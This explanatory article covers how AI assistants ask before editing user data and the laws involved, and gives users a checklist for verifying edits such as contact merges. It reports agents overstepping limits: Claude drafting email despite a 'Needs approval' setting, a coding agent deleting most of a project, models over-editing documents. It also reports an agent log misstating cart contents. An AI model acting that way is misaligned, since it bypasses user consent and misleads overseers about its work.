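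Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, is designed to ask before it sends messages, makes purchases or modifies the user's data, according to *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. Before Spark edits a shared document, spreadsheet or presentation, the user has to review and confirm the "planned edits". This is the closest any of these assistants comes to a documented preview of a change to existing content. Google doesn't say whether the user sees the old and new text side by side or a description of the edits.

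By contrast, Spark can change or delete private items in Google Tasks in bulk without asking. Google advises users to review their request before they submit it, but that review doesn't show them which changes Spark will make. For example, a user who rereads "clear out my old tasks" still can't tell which tasks Spark will treat as old.

To undo an action, the user follows a link in Spark's confirmation and corrects it by hand in the affected app. This works for a meeting moved to the wrong time if the user remembers the right one, but it helps much less with a deleted line of text that nobody remembers.

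ChatGPT is more relevant to the address book because, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, it can create, update and delete Outlook contacts if the account allows these actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that users may first see a card that names the app and describes the proposed action. OpenAI tells users to check these details and the account, but doesn't promise that the card shows the record's current values.

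OpenAI also warns that data may have changed even when an error message appears. If an action stops partway, the user should check Outlook before asking ChatGPT to repeat it. In the address book, a failed merge could already have updated one contact without deleting the other.

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that, by default, users approve each email Claude sends and each file it shares, moves or puts in the trash, unless auto mode is on. The page doesn't describe what the approval prompt shows. Claude can also edit Google Docs, Sheets and Slides live in a pane beside the chat while the user works in the same file. This isn't a preview, because each edit is already in the document when the user sees it. Claude rereads the file before each change, and Anthropic advises users to check the result if several people are editing.

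### How Siri decides whether to ask

Apple leaves more of the decision to its operating system. An app can offer Siri a list of actions, such as deleting a photo, and Siri's model chooses which one to use. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026) explains that before the action runs, the system estimates its risk from information about that type of action and the current state of the device. If the risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm. Apple considers an action riskier if it deletes data, sends data elsewhere or updates something the user shares with other people.

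Developers have to tell the system which items are shared. In an example from Apple, a calendar event counts as shared if it has attendees, so moving a meeting with six guests is more likely to trigger a prompt than moving a dentist appointment. That is a sensible use of the user's attention, because a mistake with the meeting also affects the guests.

The same logic works less well for the Kellers. Their merge consists of an update to a private contact and a deletion, and of the two, Apple describes only deletions as risky. The user might therefore get a prompt for the deletion but not for the update. If the agent overwrote a note in a private contact without deleting anything, the user might get no prompt at all.

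The confirmation shows the item's "display representation", which consists of a title, subtitle and image chosen by the app's developer. For a song, these are its name, artist and cover. For contact 902, the title would presumably be "Martin Keller Jr." A birthday or phone number in the subtitle could remind the user that the son is a different person, while a shared street address would make the mistake look reasonable.

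Developers can also write their own confirmation. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an exchange on Apple's developer forum, someone asks how to make Siri say "This will delete 42 entries" and wait for an answer. An Apple engineer replies that Siri may confirm deletions automatically and that the app can also request its own confirmation. An address book app could use this to read out the values that a merge would lose. Apple's documentation page *requestConfirmation()* tells developers to ask before any work that "might be destructive or unsafe", but lets them decide what the question includes.

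Apple added a way for apps to make these actions reversible, according to Apple's *App Intents updates*. This is also up to the developer.

This table compares the five assistants:

| Assistant | New email or meeting | Change to existing data | When the user may get no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Editable preview card | Confirmation in Spark, with a review of planned edits to shared files | Bulk changes to private tasks |
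| Copilot Cowork | Preview of the content | Usually a summary, with parameters on request | After choosing "Don't ask again", for similar actions in the same conversation |
| ChatGPT | Description of the app and action | Description of the app and action | After granting a standing permission |
| Claude | Approval prompt for sending email, contents not documented | Approval prompt for moving or trashing files, contents not documented | In auto mode, unless the automated check flags the action |
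| Siri | Title, subtitle and image of the item | Title, subtitle and image of the item | When the system considers the risk low |

The table is based on what the companies have published, and the actual prompts may show more. A company can also change a prompt without updating its help pages.

Cloudscape, the design system that Amazon Web Services uses for its cloud products, offers designers better guidance. Its *User authorized actions* (2025) advises developers to show the proposed change, its possible consequences, the exact resources affected and whether the user can reverse it. This covers much of what a user needs to know, but it doesn't mention old values, perhaps because its main examples are adding labels to a server, which replaces nothing, and deleting a whole storage container, which users can easily understand from the container's name.

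### Settings that remove the prompt

A good preview helps only if the user sees it, and most of these products let users turn off at least some prompts. ChatGPT has a setting that allows low-risk actions without asking and, for some apps, another that allows all actions. Copilot Cowork's "Don't ask again" option lasts for one conversation, and a side panel lists the permissions the user has given this way. Cowork's "Approve All" button accepts every waiting request at once, so a user could approve ten contact deletions without opening any of them.

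Claude's settings divide the tools in a connected service into those that only read data and those that write or delete it. According to Anthropic, the permission choices are "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". For Gmail, Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* reports that reading is always allowed by default, while writing and deleting need approval.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested whether such settings work as their names suggest. They examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. For each, they created a new account, granted a few permissions, asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each setting. Then they revoked the permissions and checked whether the agent had lost access.

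With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. In the browser's log, the request carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary, and Claude later said it had inferred permission from the user's instruction. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, and the user had asked for one. But the setting's name implies that the user will decide, so a user could reasonably expect to be asked before Claude creates or changes anything.

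In chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a browser on a remote computer, they found no permissions to set, and the agent opened Gmail freely. But OpenAI's current help page lists standing permissions for connected apps, so chat mode either has changed since the study or offers these settings only to some accounts.

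Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission, even if the user returned to it later. The only ways Michael and Roesner found to end the access permanently were to use the computer's own settings, where available, or to uninstall the app.

A review of 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from academic papers, looked for three qualities: little work for the user (12 systems), rules with a precise formal meaning (11), and enforcement by fixed program logic instead of an AI model's judgment (12). No system had all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

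Most of these systems try to settle in advance what an agent may do, so that the user rarely has to answer a prompt. Only three rely on the user to judge actions as they come up. Setting rules in advance is a reasonable way to stop an agent from emailing a stranger or opening bank records, but it doesn't solve the problem with the address book. The user wants the agent to merge contacts, and a rule written beforehand can't identify which contacts are different people with the same name. The survey covers how systems decide whether an action is allowed, but not what they show the user about it, which suggests that permissions researchers have paid little attention to the content of the prompt.

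### What the shared protocol requires

The assistants' developers don't control every tool an agent uses, so some of the rules come from the Model Context Protocol. It recommends but doesn't require showing users a tool's inputs, and a program that follows this recommendation can still fail to show that the allergy note would be lost.

The protocol also lets developers label tools that only read data and tools that may make destructive changes rather than only add things. If a developer leaves out the second label, programs should assume that a tool that writes data may be destructive.

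OpenAI requires apps in ChatGPT to label their tools correctly. Its developer guide, *Apps SDK*, explains that the labels indicate to both the model and the user which actions need more care. The requirement gives developers a reason to be honest, but a label applies to a tool, not to a particular call. The same tool could add an email address to contact 481 or erase a note, and its label would not change. The label can therefore help a harness decide whether to ask the user about a change, but not what to show them.

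### What developers ask of their models

Two other documents set out how the models themselves should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks its models to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and to control and communicate the side effects of their actions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks for special care with destructive actions, because the moment just before one is usually when stopping for human confirmation is most worth the delay. It also says that waiting for an answer can have drawbacks, and encourages Claude to look for alternatives, such as making its choices clear and reversible.

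The constitution's rules on honesty may be more useful for previews than its rules on asking. Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and should volunteer information the user would want. The description "Merged two entries for Martin Keller" would break the spirit of both rules if Claude knew the merge removed a phone number the user still needed.

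However, these rules can't help with a mistake the model hasn't noticed, such as treating the Kellers as one man. Both documents also describe the behavior developers aim for in training, and a model may not behave that way. They can improve the summary, but neither requires a program to compute a diff.

### Data protection law and other people's details

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how people and organizations handle information about identifiable individuals. It doesn't apply to someone acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", and its introductory text gives "the holding of addresses" as an example. A user with a private address book therefore has no duties to the Kellers under the GDPR.

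That exemption has limits. Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, put details about herself and 18 parish colleagues on a website. In 2003, the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that this was not a personal or household activity because it published the details to an unlimited number of people. A user whose agent posted the address book online would probably lose the exemption too. The exemption also doesn't cover a caterer who keeps customers' names and allergies for work.

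The exemption also protects only the user. According to the same introductory text, the regulation still applies to those who "provide the means for processing personal data" for household activities, so companies such as Google and OpenAI have duties even when the user has none. Their exact duties depend on whether they are controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, or processors, which handle it on someone else's behalf. A company can be a controller for some uses and a processor for others.

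Four GDPR requirements are relevant to an agent's edits. They are easiest to understand by supposing that the caterer is the one with the 1,200 contacts.

The first duty is accuracy. Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. If the merged record gives the father his son's email address, the caterer has to correct it. But the duty concerns the state of the records, so the caterer could meet it either by checking each merge beforehand or by finding and fixing mistakes promptly afterward.

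The second requirement, integrity and confidentiality, includes protection against "accidental loss, destruction or damage". The lost allergy note is an example of accidental loss, and a serious one, because the GDPR gives health information extra protection. The regulation also requires "appropriate technical or organisational measures" here, without specifying any. A preview could be such a measure, as could a backup or a rule that prevents agents from deleting notes.

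The third is transparency, which is a poor basis for requiring a preview. The controller owes it to the people the data is about, here the Kellers and the friend with the allergy, but the person who needs the preview is the caterer. The controller has to tell people things such as why it uses their data and who receives it, but doesn't have to notify them before each edit. Even when an agent edits the user's own calendar or health records, general information about the processing would not show which entry is about to change.

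Data protection by design is the broadest of the four. Article 25 requires controllers to build in safeguards that put the other principles into practice "in an effective manner". Controllers can take into account the cost, the available technology and the risk to people. This is the best argument for a preview under the GDPR. A diff of two contact records costs very little to compute, the technology is decades old, and the harm could be severe if an allergy is missing from a record. A regulator could therefore reasonably find that a company had not done enough if it let an agent delete customers' records without a preview. But the company could answer that it had other effective safeguards, such as a reliable way to restore deleted records.

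In January 2026, the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, released a report on agentic AI, which stresses that organizations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data. Spain's authority, the AEPD, published longer guidance in February that covers risks from an agent's memory, data access and autonomy, and includes human oversight among the safeguards. These documents help organizations apply existing law, but they can't create a legal duty to show a diff.

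### The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the person supervising a system. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, including through suitable interface tools. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

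If Article 14 applied to the address book, an approval prompt that shows only "update contact 481" would probably not meet its requirement that people can interpret the output. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to show the actual change, but could choose another form of oversight, because the article sets a goal without prescribing how to meet it.

But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI used for specific purposes in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. An AI assistant that tidies contacts is not on the list.

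A system used in an area that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk can still fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act's introductory text gives the example of detecting duplicates among a large number of applications. That example fits a program that only flags possible duplicates, but an agent that merges and deletes records does more, so a company that relied on the example for such an agent would be taking a risk.

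The Act requires approval of a specific result in one case. When certain systems identify someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and migration. The rule doesn't specify what those people must be shown.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rule that people must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system kept the August 2, 2026 date. That rule covers ordinary assistants, but it does not require disclosure of what the assistant is about to do.

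### Laws that give buyers a chance to correct mistakes

Laws on electronic contracts come closer to requiring a preview, because they deal with a specific action at a specific time. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is now law in 49 states. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" may be able to cancel the effect of the transaction. An electronic agent is any program that acts without human review, including a simple online checkout.

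Someone who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering light bulbs from an online shop can avoid the order if the shop's program "did not provide an opportunity for the prevention or correction of the error". The buyer must also tell the seller promptly on learning of the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

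The section makes the seller bear the cost of a mistake if there was no chance to catch it. The official commentary gives a confirmation screen as one way to provide that chance, so a rule like this can lead to previews without requiring or mentioning them.

The section protects the user of an AI agent much less well, because it covers an error "made by the individual". If a buyer correctly asked for ten light bulbs and their own agent ordered 100, the buyer made no typing mistake. The transaction would also be between two programs. The outcome would then probably depend on the ordinary law of mistake and any contract between the parties. Under another section of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

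Article 11 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive, from 2000, requires online sellers to give customers "appropriate, effective and accessible technical means" to find and correct input errors before they place an order. Businesses can agree to waive this requirement between themselves, but consumers can't waive it. It also doesn't cover contracts made entirely by email. A later directive on consumer rights requires the seller to also show a consumer the main features of the purchase and the total price directly before the order.

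These rules assume that the person buying is the one looking at the screen. If a user asks an agent to book a table for four and the agent enters five, the restaurant's website may show an adequate review page, which the agent accepts before completing the booking. The website has done what the law requires, but the user never saw the page. For the safeguard to work, the harness would have to show the user the review page before the final click.

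Neither set of rules covers changes an agent makes to the user's own address book. The American law applies to dealings between two or more parties in business, commerce or government, and the European rules protect people who place orders. Merging two contacts involves no seller and no order to cancel.

### Does any of this require a preview of the actual change?

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies what an ordinary personal assistant must show before it edits someone's personal data. The AI Act's oversight rule is strict about what a supervisor must be able to understand, but it doesn't cover these assistants. The GDPR covers the companies that make them and requires them to handle data safely and accurately, but it doesn't prescribe a particular screen.

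Payments are the exception. The EU's dynamic linking rule requires a preview of the amount and payee and ties the approval to them, so lawmakers can require this for a specific action. A law on edits to personal data would have to cover more, because contacts, calendars, photos and medical notes have different fields, and data can be lost from each in different ways.

A general rule could avoid this problem by stating the required result instead of listing fields. For example, it might require that users can see every existing value an agent is about to change or delete. The laws above don't prevent companies from showing these values now, but a company that shows only a summary is probably not breaking a rule on previews.

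The companies' own terms don't require adequate disclosure either. Microsoft tells people who use Cowork with personal accounts, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." A user who approves a summary of the Keller merge may therefore be held responsible for the loss of a phone number that the summary never mentioned.

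## How can a user check a proposed edit in practice?

A user who can't rely on products or laws for an adequate preview can still check a change before approving it. The eight steps below start with checks that take seconds and can expose the biggest mistakes. Checks of single values come later because they take longer and each covers less of the change. No experiment appears to have tested this order as a whole.

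1. Restate the request in one sentence, including what should stay the same.
2. Compare the scope of the proposed change with that sentence.
3. Reconcile the totals.
4. Read the deletions and overwritten values before the additions.
5. Check identity wherever two records share a name.
6. Find out where each new value came from.
7. Check who will receive a message.
8. Confirm how to undo the change, and until when.

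### The request and its scope

For the address book, the sentence could be "Combine entries that belong to the same person, keep every note and working phone number, and leave all other contacts alone." It's best for the user to write this before opening the preview, so that the agent's idea of the task doesn't replace their own. Writing it also reveals decisions that the request to "merge the duplicates" left open, such as what to do with old phone numbers.

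The user should next check which accounts, kinds of data and kinds of action the change involves. Merging duplicates in a personal address book should only update and delete contacts in that account. If the preview includes a calendar entry or the family's shared address book, the user should ask why before approving the change.

These two steps come first because wrong goals and wrong scope were the most common model errors in the public reports of file damage, and users can often spot both without reading individual values. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the programming agent Cursor turned off its delete protection so that it could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A user who saw the number of deletions would have known something was wrong, whatever the files contained.

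### Reconciling the totals

The number of contacts after a change should equal the number before, plus any the agent creates, minus any it deletes. Merging two records deletes one of them, so 150 merges should turn 1,200 contacts into 1,050. If the preview ends at 1,041, the change would remove nine more contacts than 150 two-record merges should. The agent may have marked them for deletion as out of date, or it may have added a third record to some of the merges. The user should ask for the nine names before approving anything.

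A correct final total is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that deleted nine unrelated contacts and created nine new ones would also end at 1,050. Counting each kind of change separately avoids this problem:

| | Expected | Preview ending at 1,041 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts updated | 150 | 150 |
| Contacts deleted | 150 | 159 |
| Contacts created | 0 | 0 |
| Contacts unchanged | 900 | 891 |
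| Final total | 1,050 | 1,041 |

The same arithmetic works for a single field. Suppose 60 of the 300 records have notes, and no pair has two. After the merges, 60 contacts should still have notes. If only 59 do, the agent has lost one, and the user has found the problem with the allergy note without reading any notes. (If some pairs have two notes and the agent combines them, the expected number falls by one for each such pair.)

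But totals can't expose the Keller merge, because it counts as one update and one deletion, like any other merge. Users may also stop after checking the totals, because sums are satisfying to check. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often checked the parts of a task with a clear right answer, such as calculations, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Deletions, overwritten values and conflicts

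The user should first check which values the edit would delete or overwrite, while their attention is fresh. An overwritten value is a loss even if the preview labels it "updated". A lost value leaves nothing in the address book to notice later, whereas the user may still notice and remove an unwanted addition.

With 150 merges, the user needs to sort the list. One useful way is by conflict, meaning that both records have a value in the same field and the values differ. These four pairs show how the sorting works:

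| Pair | Phone numbers | Birthdays | Conflicts | What the merge would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Keller and Martin Keller Jr. | Different | Different | 2 | Phone number, birthday, "Jr." |
| David Osei, two entries | Different | Same | 1 | Old work number |
| Ana Costa, two entries | Same | Same | 0 | Allergy note |
| Lena Fischer, two entries | Same | Missing from one | 0 | Nothing |

The Kellers, father and son, come first in the sorted list. Different birthdays should count for more than different phone numbers, because one person can have several numbers but only one date of birth. Sorting by phone number alone would mix the Kellers with everyone who has changed jobs or phone companies.

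Ana Costa's merge is one of the two bad ones, but it appears near the bottom because only one of her records has a note, so the note conflicts with nothing. To find this merge, the user has to sort again, by whether the merged record would be missing any value from the old ones.

Conflict sorting also depends on how complete the records are. If the son's entry had no birthday, the Kellers would have only one conflict, and their case would look much like David Osei's.

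### Checking identity

Credit bureaus, which keep records of people's borrowing, have long had the Keller problem. They call a record that combines two people's histories a "mixed file." According to Experian's *How Can I Separate the Credit Reports of a Father and Son?*, mixed files are rare, but the most common cause is a father and son with the same name. The two may also share an address and a birth month, and their Social Security numbers may differ by only a digit or two.

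A shared street address is poor evidence that two Martin Kellers are the same person. The full date of birth and the name suffix are much better evidence, and the user may already know that there are two people with that name.

How much agreement to require depends partly on the name. *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care* describes the rules for people who compared health records in Rio de Janeiro by hand:

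- If the name was common, two records matched only if all the other details agreed.
- If the name was rare, they matched even if some details disagreed.
- For names in between, the date of birth had to agree, along with either the address or the mother's name.

The rule for rare names is risky in an address book. Two strangers are unlikely to share a rare name, but a father and son may well share one. Users who keep relatives in their contacts should apply the strict rule to all of them.

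It will remain unclear whether some pairs of contacts are the same person. *Data mining technique for identifying mortality patterns in a pulmonary tuberculosis cohort*, which linked patients' records, treated such pairs as different people. That is a sensible default for contacts too, because a leftover duplicate is a small nuisance and the user can merge it later.

### New values, messages and undo

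A merge should only combine existing data, so every value in the merged record should appear in one of the two original records. If a value doesn't, the agent may have found it in an email or on a website, or made it up. The user should ask for the source and open it. If the source is an email announcing new bank details or a new phone number, calling the old number is a better check, because a scammer could have written the email.

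Merging private contacts shouldn't send any messages. If the agent wants to send one, the user needs to see the recipients and the text separately from the merges. The user might even notice the mistake when reading a draft to Martin Keller about which of his two numbers is current.

Before approving the merges, the user should write down the time, because undoing changes in bulk in Google Contacts requires choosing a time to go back to. The undo also removes contacts added since that time, so it's worth exporting the current list before undoing and adding those contacts back afterward. Contacts deleted from Google's separate "Other contacts" list never appear in the trash, so the user has to recover them with a bulk undo.

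On Apple devices, restoring contacts from iCloud replaces them on all the user's devices, according to Apple's *If you accidentally deleted your contacts, calendars, or bookmarks from iCloud*. iCloud saves the current contacts first.

### What a spot check can prove

Checking all 150 merges is slow, so a user might carefully check 30 chosen at random. Even if all 30 are right, some of the other 120 could still be wrong.

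Let K be the number of wrong merges among the 150. The chance that none of them is in the sample is a product of K fractions:

P(none in the sample) = 120/150 × 119/149 × 118/148 × …

The first wrong merge has 120 places outside the sample among 150 places in all. If it is outside, the next one has 119 places outside among the remaining 149, and so on. This gives the following results:

| Wrong merges (K) | Chance that the sample contains none |
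|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 32.2% |
| 12 | 6.1% |
| 13 | 4.8% |

A user who checks 30 merges and finds no mistakes can rule out, at 95% confidence, 13 or more wrong merges in the list, because that many would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The user still can't rule out 12 wrong merges, or 8% of the list.

A sample of 30 of the 150 merges has only a 20% chance of including a particular bad merge. To raise that to 95%, the user would have to check 143 merges. The chance that a sample of 30 contains both the Keller merge and Ana Costa's is 3.9%.

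These figures also assume that the user recognizes every bad merge they look at. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action blocked only about 60% of overreach. If the user recognized 60% of bad merges, a sample with no apparent mistakes would be consistent with up to 22 wrong merges.

Vets face the same problem when they try to show that cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Vets instead choose a low level of infection and calculate how likely they would be to find nothing if the disease were present at that level. They can improve their chances of detecting the disease by first testing the animals most likely to be infected, a method called risk-based sampling.

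Nine of the 150 address book merges have conflicting birthdays or suffixes or would lose a note, and both bad merges are among them. A user who reads those nine will see both bad merges, but a user who reads 30 chosen at random will probably see neither. Users should therefore check the riskiest edits before checking a random sample.

A random sample can still reveal widespread mistakes afterward that the sorting rules don't cover. Suppose the agent also erases nicknames in 30 of the other 141 merges, and nobody thought to sort by nickname. Ten merges drawn at random from the 141 have a 92% chance of including at least one of these, though a random sample is likely to miss rarer mistakes.

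### Changing a calendar

For a calendar change, the user should first check whether it affects one date or a whole series. They should then check the old and new times, with time zones if anyone is traveling, and the list of guests who will be notified. Moving a meeting shouldn't change the number of events, so if the preview shows one more or one fewer, the edit probably creates a copy or deletes an event.

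If the agent moves a single meeting to the wrong time, moving it back by hand is usually better than restoring the whole calendar. Apple warns that restoring an earlier version from iCloud replaces the calendars on all the user's devices and erases their sharing settings. Apple also says that iCloud doesn't resend invitations for recently created events. Techlicious warns that guests will get a new invitation, but Apple is more likely to be right because it runs the service. Either way, the user should tell the guests about the correction directly.

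### Checking a rewritten document

When an agent rewrites a document, the user needs to check both that it made the requested change and that it left everything else alone. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word files, scores these separately because an agent can succeed at one and fail at the other.

Agents often change more than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) asked models to repair faulty programs for which the smallest correct fix was known. Many strong models fixed the faults but rewrote much more code than necessary. GPT-5.5, for example, repaired 82% of the programs at its high reasoning setting, but its excess changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

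Some of the unrequested changes are errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers and recipes. Each model made an edit and then reversed it, which should restore the original exactly. The three best models had damaged 3% to 6% of the content after one round trip, and about 25% on average after ten. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

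Laban and colleagues found that the errors were few but severe, and that they accumulated. After several rounds of editing, the user should therefore compare the document with the original as well as the previous draft. Names, dates, amounts and the word "not" deserve the closest attention, because a small change to any of them can alter or reverse the meaning. Giving the models tools to edit files directly didn't reduce the damage in the basic setup the researchers tested.

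In a shared document, the user should also check that the agent's edit is based on the current version. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that reads a whole file, works on it while a co-author revises a section, and then writes back its own full copy. This makes the requested edit but erases the co-author's revision. Comparing the result with the version the agent read wouldn't show the loss, because that version didn't contain the revision either.

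### Correcting a medical or financial record

For these records, the user should first confirm the full name and date of birth on the record. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* reports that 5% to 10% of hospitals' electronic records are duplicates, and warns that overwriting one patient's record with another's data creates a safety risk. The user should then compare the proposed value with an original document, such as a lab report or bank statement, rather than with the agent's summary of it.

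In a survey reported in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) said they had noticed errors in their own records. Most described wrong information, and fewer described missing information. Missing information may be less common or just harder to notice, so it makes sense to ask what a correction would remove, especially if the record lists allergies or medicines.

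If an agent drafts a complaint about a mixed credit file, the user should check every account that the draft attributes to someone else. If one of those accounts is actually the user's, they would be asking the bureau to remove a genuine part of their credit history. *What to look for*, a guide from the website that provides free US credit reports, recommends writing to every bureau that has the wrong information and including one's full name with any suffix, date of birth, address and Social Security number. Someone who received the letter by mistake could misuse those details, so the user should check the recipients as carefully as the text.

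### When the product shows only a summary

If the approval prompt shows only "Merge 150 duplicates", the user should first export a copy of the data. In Google Contacts, the user selects all the contacts and chooses "Export" from the menu. Google's *Export, back up, or restore contacts* recommends the "Google CSV" format for backups, and the file also opens in a spreadsheet. The user should keep it somewhere the agent can't access.

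The user can then ask the agent for the missing details, for example: "Don't change anything yet. For each merge, list every value in both records, what you will keep and what will disappear." If the agent replies with a few lines about 300 records, the reply is probably incomplete. Gong and colleagues suggest a similar quick check for code, asking whether the description seems too short for the size of the change. In their study, understating the scope was the most common error among faulty descriptions of reorganized code (40.5%).

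A list written by the agent is weaker evidence than one computed by the application, because an agent that overlooks a note in the merge may overlook it in the list too. The user can compare a few entries with the exported file, starting with records they know contain notes. A better check is to have the agent write a small program that compares the exported records with the planned ones. The program may leave out a field, so the user should check that its output includes a loss they already know about.

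Trying a small batch gives the user real results to examine. They could name five pairs for the agent to merge, export the contacts again and compare the two files. The five should be difficult cases, since five random pairs would have only a 3.3% chance of including the Kellers. One could be a pair in which only the older record has a note. If the agent drops that note, it will probably drop others, and the user can correct the instruction before the remaining merges.

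For a few doubtful pairs, the user could skip the agent and use Google's own merge tool, which can separate the contacts again.

### After the change

Suppose the user rejects the Keller merge, has the agent add Ana Costa's note and approves the rest. That leaves 149 merges, so the address book should then contain 1,051 contacts, and the trash should contain 149 more than before.

The user should get these numbers from the address book itself. In the opening study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent's log showed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

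For a fuller check, the user can export the contacts again and compare the two files. Every difference should be on the list the user approved, apart from edits the user made in the meantime. The user should check those edits separately, because the agent may have overwritten a phone number that the user saved while it was working. The user should also open both Kellers' entries and Ana Costa's. On a computer, Google shows a history of changes at the bottom of each contact, though older contacts may not have one.

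It's best to do all this on the same day, while the user still remembers what they approved and has made few other changes that an undo would erase. The user should keep the first export well beyond Google's 30-day limit, because nobody may notice that a friend's allergy note is missing until the friend next comes to dinner.
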